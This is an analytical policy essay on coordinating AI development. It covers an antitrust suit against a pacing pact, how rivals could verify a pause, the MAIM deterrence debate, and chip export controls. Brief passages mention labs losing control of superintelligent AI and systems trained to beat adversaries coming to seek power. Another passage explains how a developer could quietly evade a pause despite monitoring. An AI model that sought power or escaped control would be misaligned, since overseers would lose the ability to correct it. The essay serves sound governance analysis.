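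The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks about several weeks of talks as the confirmation. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present these remarks as proof that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

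To win, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies had agreed to limit their progress, and this is the weak point in their case. A chief executive who says a rival is right about the need to slow down has not promised to delay a product. Altman's only firm promise on 12 September concerned evaluators, and Lehane was talking about work on safety. OpenAI's second training pause and Anthropic's later delay may look like evidence of an agreement, even though each company gave its own reasons. Public talk of coordination can therefore make it legally riskier for a company to hold back alone.

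The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, since the engineers in the 1978 case lost even though they may have been sincere.

The suit asks for an injunction against the alleged coordination and for treble damages, meaning three times the loss. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and the pact makes the service 10% less valuable for six months. The loss is $12, or $36 when tripled. For ten million subscribers, the total is $360 million. California's safety law caps the penalty for breaking a published safety plan at $1 million, so a developer could owe far more for slowing down with its rivals. The plaintiffs would struggle to prove the 10%, however, because they would have to show how good the models would have been without the pact.

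No court had considered these arguments when Stan described the case in September, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. For now, the suit mainly shows that such a claim can be filed within a week.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

OpenAI's Lehane told reporters that the three companies could work together on safety under existing law, without a waiver. Amodei thinks some of the conversations require a waiver and that the government should mediate. Both could be right, because they may have different conversations in mind. Companies can probably write a common safety test without a waiver, but they probably can't agree on a common speed of development without one.

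Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect work on AI safety. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the Buist suit.

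Congress could exempt AI companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate their pace, but they could use the exemption for ordinary collusion. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks that would not need one (Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). American antitrust regulators had also signalled scepticism by mid-September. The German carmakers are a good reason for caution, since their engineers had met for years to discuss technology before the companies agreed to fit smaller tanks. AI companies that met every month to discuss pace could easily start to discuss prices or how to divide up customers.

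The Buist plaintiffs do not object to one alternative, in which the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution, because developers that stop at a threshold set by law are not conspiring, but in June he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law that would bind every developer. This approach avoids most of the antitrust problem, but the companies would have to wait for a legislature, and they say they have little time.

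### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down together when his own company, Anthropic, was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. He adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. If every company slows down equally, their order stays the same, which suits the leader. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

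Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading companies may be sincere, but argues that slowing down would also give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid model improvement has created. Berkowitz mentions a political motive. In September, members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, so the companies may have seen a voluntary slowdown as the best way to avoid a harsher one.

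One reply is that OpenAI also endorsed pacing, although it had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue and so had little reason to preserve that ranking. But both companies might gain at the expense of smaller developers, who would find it harder to pay for evaluators, audits and lawyers.

The design of the limit matters more than the proposer's motives. A cap that froze every company's research computing at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a capability threshold would affect the leader first. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale, Anthropic is at 98 and a rival is at 90. Anthropic would soon have to stop until it had better safeguards, while the rival could keep improving. Anthropic would regain its advantage once its safeguards were ready, unless it shared them. A law could require companies to share their safeguards, or they could publish their methods voluntarily,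 as Amodei says they should.

Other parts of his proposal go against the interests of a company that only wants protection. He opposes using federal law to stop states from going further, and he says that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, because the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it conflicts with its own interests.

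Mowshowitz has a more serious criticism, which would apply even if Amodei's motives were pure. Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also pushes them to build more capable models sooner. If those practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, they add too little safety to make up for the faster race.

On the day of the first essay, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, they were trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses partly meet his challenge. Slowing down is risky, however, because a company that does it alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that do it together may end up in court.

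### Copying, where interests align

The same companies find it much easier to unite against distillation, the copying of their models through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have joined Anthropic in condemning it, according to tokenfeed.

AI companies can cooperate against the copying of their products without facing a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that blocks a fraudulent account protects its own product whatever its rivals do. If it also warns them how to recognise such accounts, it loses almost nothing and may receive useful warnings in return. No company gains by secretly letting the copying continue, so they don't need to verify each other's compliance. A joint slowdown does create a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would profit if it kept going while the others stopped.

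The two efforts are connected, however. If American companies could stop Chinese developers from copying their models, their lead would last longer, giving them more time for a slowdown. These measures would also protect the companies' revenue, so success against copying would be weak evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices for safety.

### What rivals would have to see

A company that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Their announcements are not enough, because the most important work happens on models that nobody outside the company has used.

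| What a company would have to verify | Possible check | State of the check in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rival has really paused or delayed a training run | Evaluators who can see its training systems and computing records | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators; OpenAI has promised them |
| Whether a rival uses a new model for research during a waiting period | Records of internal use | Anthropic has a 14-day rule, but no common rule exists |
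| How capable a rival's unreleased models are | The same tests at every company, run by an independent body | Amodei has proposed it; the companies have not announced a common threshold |
| Whether safeguards and security are good enough to resume | An auditor with a shared standard | The White House accord calls for auditors, but its minimum standards are not due until January |
| Whether Chinese developers are slowing down as well | Inspections under an agreement between governments | None; the hotline covers only incidents |

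Embedded evaluators would help with most of these because they work inside the company and can look at training as well as finished products. They could tell rivals that a company had kept its word without revealing how its models work, which would avoid the main difficulty of copying the nuclear industry's mutual inspections.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments back them with serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can publish a complaint or leave, but cannot stop a training run. In a pact among companies, publicity might be enough, since a rival that learned of cheating could resume at full speed. That threat protects the pact only if the evaluators report quickly, because with a 14-day wait, a report that arrives a month late is useless.

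Computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress. A company could stop its largest training run, use the same chips to find a better method, and catch up quickly when the pause ended. Evaluators would have to understand what the researchers were doing as well as how many chips were running. As AI models take over more of that research, evaluators will have more work to follow and less time to follow it.

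## Threats between states against each other's AI projects

Amodei would slow American AI companies by no more than their lead over China, because no court can order Chinese developers to slow down too. Some strategists think governments could restrain each other's developers more harshly, by threatening to wreck any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued that the United States and China were already approaching such a standoff. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

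### Why a state might fear a rival's AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would also be in danger. Both risks would give rivals a reason to stop the project before it was finished.

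A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the threats to work because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier developers need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most developers have weak security, and they depend on fragile supply chains for chips. Fixing these weaknesses would take time that developers in a race don't want to lose. Under this form of deterrence, called deterrence by denial, a state has little reason to start a project that it expects to be sabotaged before it can finish.

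The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still retaliate after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows in a simple model why that standoff was fairly stable. Suppose a first strike costs I and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize, V, satisfies

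V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must exceed 910. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can therefore wait.

In this model of the AI race, waiting is unsafe for the follower because the leader will either control its AI and dominate the follower completely, or lose control and ruin both. The follower cannot retaliate afterwards, so any deterrence has to come before the leader finishes. This reasoning underlies MAIM, but it also gives a nervous government a reason to attack early.

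Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends. In their view, MAIM describes this situation, and its accompanying proposals (talks about thresholds, graduated responses and inspections) are meant to make it less dangerous. They don't call for an attack on any existing project.

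This defence covers only part of the thesis. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the thesis's supporters both forecast that states will behave this way and recommend that policymakers help the standoff to last. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja also go beyond description when they defend threats of sabotage as justified self-defence.

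### A line that both sides can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has criticized MAIM, even though its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states may need to threaten each other but doubts that MAIM's threat would work. It checks MAIM against seven conditions from research on deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to explain the line and see when the state crosses it.

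Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors, as the line. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A developer can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, yet people still directed the research. It is hard to say what higher percentage would count as full automation.

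Moving the line back to dangerous capabilities doesn't solve the problem. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, so a rival cannot easily forbid one and allow the other. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. NATO has not announced exactly when it would shoot one down, but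 Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

Both examples involve acts that governments already recognize as hostile. An AI training run looks like ordinary business unless a rival state decides to treat it as hostile, so ambiguity about what would trigger a response is riskier. A developer might trigger one without knowing it, and its government might mistake the response for unprovoked aggression.

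MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to detect and leave more time to react. But this would also stop a great deal of useful AI, so governments that want the economic benefits would be reluctant to accept it.

### Seeing a breach in time

A secret training run leaves no trace comparable to the gas emissions that exposed the breach of the Montreal Protocol. Foreign spies would therefore have to judge how capable a model is, which even its developers often don't know for sure.

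Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten something else until its rival let inspectors in, but countries tend to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on ordinary espionage at first, since security at most developers is so poor. They think states would accept inspections later, because both sides would find mutual suspicion too dangerous.

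Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one suspicious project in fifty is a real bid for dominance. If analysts recognize 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects, about five of every six alarms will be false. That error rate would be too high for a government that responded to each alarm with missiles, though it would be tolerable if the response were a diplomatic protest.

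In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who studies deterrence at the research organization RAND, fears that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", possibly leading to a standoff in which a misreading starts a war. Delaney suggests that the Chinese government might instead see every sign of an American breakthrough and not be alarmed, because many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

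### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved copy. Saboteurs would struggle to damage hardware across many sites with different equipment and owners. In a small number of war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The players were free to escalate, but both sides continued development at a slower pace.

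Mazarr argues that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think conventional weapons could reach today's data centres, and Delaney lists the counterargument that computing power is still very centralized. Both points may hold for now, but a country that felt threatened could spread the work across more sites.

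Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

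The leading country may be the one most tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in all of them, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM relies on threats from the side that is behind, but if they are right, threats may instead protect the leader.

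Delaney tries to quantify the whole argument, dividing it into three steps and treating China as the state that feels threatened.

| Step | Delaney's probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| If so, China's attacks or sabotage delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
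| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American developers might continue in protected or scattered sites |

One researcher guessed the probability of each step that MAIM depends on. Multiplied together, these guesses give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. The same guesses give a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation in which China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down.

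Denial also has a weakness that better sabotage would not fully fix. Critics at RAND noted that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 5. If sabotage defeats nine attempts in ten, trying is worth 5 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state tries. A punishment of 6 for each failed attempt would deter it. If success is worth 1,000, the punishment has to exceed 105. MIRI concludes that with stakes this high, MAIM would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment and far more likely to start a war.

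Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as fully automated research. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would at least know what they were facing. These benefits are real, but they would only slow the race and perhaps make it a little safer.

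### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, because governments used force to stop a rival from acquiring a technology rather than to win an ongoing war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear work.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid achieved its immediate aim, since Iraq never made plutonium there. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to launch a determined secret programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites unknown to inspectors, and outsiders learned how large the effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

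Defenders of the raid on Osirak can point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. No one can know whether Iraq would have had one if the reactor had survived, because Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and foreign technicians would have been present. Israel had more success in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor in 2007 and the programme is not known to have been rebuilt. But Syria was poorer than Iraq and soon fell into civil war, so it is a weak guide to how China or the United States would react.

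Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is an example of sabotage without bombs. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept enriching uranium. The worm may also have delayed Iran's program and made its engineers distrust their equipment, though these effects are harder to measure.

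The United States and Israel heavily damaged Iranian nuclear sites when they bombed them in June 2025, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. Losing track of a rival's AI project in this way would be a serious problem, since a standoff depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing.

However, a short delay matters more in AI than in nuclear weapons. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR has found, a six-month setback leaves a project with AI that can complete tasks only slightly more than a third as long as it otherwise could. Six months could be enough time for a rival to catch up, or for researchers to test a safeguard. The nuclear cases also can't show how many governments never started a weapons programme because they feared an attack.

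After an attack, an AI developer still has its methods and any copies of its models stored elsewhere, so its project is harder to set back in this respect than a nuclear program, which needs years to replace a bombed reactor. But losing tens of thousands of advanced chips would delay the developer for a long time, because only a few companies make them.

### Whether restraint would be safe

In the example above, stopping was worth nothing to the state that stopped. If that state could be sure that its rival would also stop, or would never use AI to dominate it, stopping might be worth 10, and the state would prefer it to an attempt worth 5. Deterrence therefore depends on a promise as well as a threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes this as a trust game, in which both states prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone.

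*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. First, a promise may no longer bind a country once AI has made it far stronger, because other countries could not punish it for breaking the promise. Second, a rival may believe the current president but worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anyone who held it.

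Public promises usually work because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. An aggressive government could also make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait until it was strong enough to break it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that states will not trust each other, and say that American promises would not reassure Russia.

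Patell and Guest are more hopeful because real governments are uncertain about so much. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's government. The overall risk is 10%. If American policy lowers the 40% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack even though the rival still doesn't trust the United States. An American promise not to destroy the rival's government may also have to last only until the rival catches up.

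One measure they consider is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. Delaney mentions a stricter version, in which a model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without this limit. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. The rival would also need a way to check that the US military did not keep another model without it.

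Mazarr proposes that both countries drop the threats, formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their own data centres, infrastructure and societies better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress. These plans might prevent a war, but they would do little to slow AI development, and a better-protected developer could race with less fear of attack.

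This doesn't worry Mazarr, partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields, so no country would suddenly be at another's mercy. Amodei's report that AI began to speed up its own development in summer 2026 is some evidence against this view, although faster progress could still be gradual.

### Denying a rival the chips

A government can also slow a rival's AI without attacking anything, by refusing to sell it the hardware. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy came to focus on chips as a chokepoint after officials became convinced that advanced AI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processors, and that experts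 think the number could reach millions by 2030.

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export chips above certain performance levels to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, which also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and issues the licences. The bureau can fine exporters and blacklist foreign buyers. The Justice Department can prosecute people who knowingly break the rules, and they face up to 20 years in prison. Sellers have to do much of the checking because they know who is buying, which officials usually don't.

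Smugglers exploit the fact that a chip's first buyer may not be its final user. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. In a related case, prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

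Such cases show that detection is possible, but investigators relied on documents and payments, not on location data from the chips. The prosecutions also give only a lower limit on the amount of smuggling, as known cartels do for price-fixing. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Their central estimate was 140,000, more than five times the number used to train GPT-4. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

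A customer in China can sometimes rent computers in another country instead of smuggling in chips. Chips that report their location would make both routes easier to detect, and Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks among the tools that could later support an agreement between states.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody knows by how much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Yet four years after the controls began, China's leading developers are still only months behind. They have copied ideas, used their chips more efficiently and bought more chips from Chinese manufacturers. Delaney suggests that the shortage could matter more later, because a country with too few chips might be unable to keep up even if it stole the best models. If AI systems take over AI research, the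 number of chips a country has will determine how many of these systems it can run.

American policy has also been inconsistent. On the day the Justice Department announced the Houston case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, one of the smuggled chips, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the controls depended as much on what the government was paid as on the danger of selling the chips.

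Even perfectly enforced export controls on chips would not deter in the usual sense, because they hinder China's development of advanced AI whether its developers are careful or reckless, and so give them no reason to be careful. To change their conduct, the United States would have to offer more chips in return for verified restraint, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with countries that obeyed its limits. Critics would object that China could keep using the chips if it later abandoned that restraint.

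### How state threats reach companies

Private companies build America's frontier models, but a foreign state may not distinguish between those companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at Go. The analysts treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company could therefore attract threats against its country even if no government had asked it to race.

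The threatened government could respond by restraining its developers, for example by requiring inspections or limiting automated research, partly to show the rival that nothing alarming is going on. These rules would bind every domestic developer at once. Delaney thinks an American retreat might not look like a retreat, because the government could say it was slowing down for its own safety reasons.

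But the government could also help the companies work faster and in secret. It might move their work into protected sites, give them public money and classify the results. MIRI warns that officials may let companies continue because they fear that any interference would destroy the country's chance of winning. Patell and Guest add that frightened governments might build and use AI more recklessly to keep up.

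Secrecy would seriously weaken other forms of restraint. Outside evaluators could not tell rivals what they had seen in a classified project, and employees who reported a danger could be accused of revealing state secrets. California's safety law also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

MAIM is also in tension with ordinary safety rules on security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them from theft. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race similarly includes not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments can see what is happening. But if a foreign intelligence service can reach a model, criminals may be able to reach it too, and theft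 would help a laggard compete.

No published evidence shows that foreign threats have made a frontier developer more cautious. The chip controls have had a visible effect, but mainly on how Chinese developers obtain and use computing power. Companies threatened with sabotage would probably buy more security first, since that protects their business whatever governments decide.

### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

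Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. Sabotage and attacks work best against large data centres, but researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, chips keep improving, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Eventually someone could build a more capable model than today's best without a data centre large enough to target. Unless states had reached an agreement by then, the only threats left to them would be more dangerous ones.

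Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also unsure whether a long standoff would make AI safer, and whether deterrence is more likely than an open race to end in nuclear war. A long standoff would give researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But each state would want AI that could outmanoeuvre its rival, and training systems to prevail over an adversary may encourage them to seek power.

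Advocates of racing argue that AI will give the winner decisive power and that China will try to get it, so the United States cannot risk holding back. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version of this argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended pursuing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

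The conclusion depends heavily on what China is doing. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that artificial general intelligence is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Rendall and colleagues also see no sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American sprint could persuade it to start. Neither source can rule out a secret Chinese project, and China's leaders could change course quickly.

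Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, so in a revised version of their payoff table they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it still does better to race against one that races. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, not on rivalry alone.

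CNAS wants the United States to prepare for both cases. It recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards artificial general intelligence. But it also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and holding an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese project. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The officials could use it to explain which projects would alarm them, so that intelligence agencies would not have to guess.
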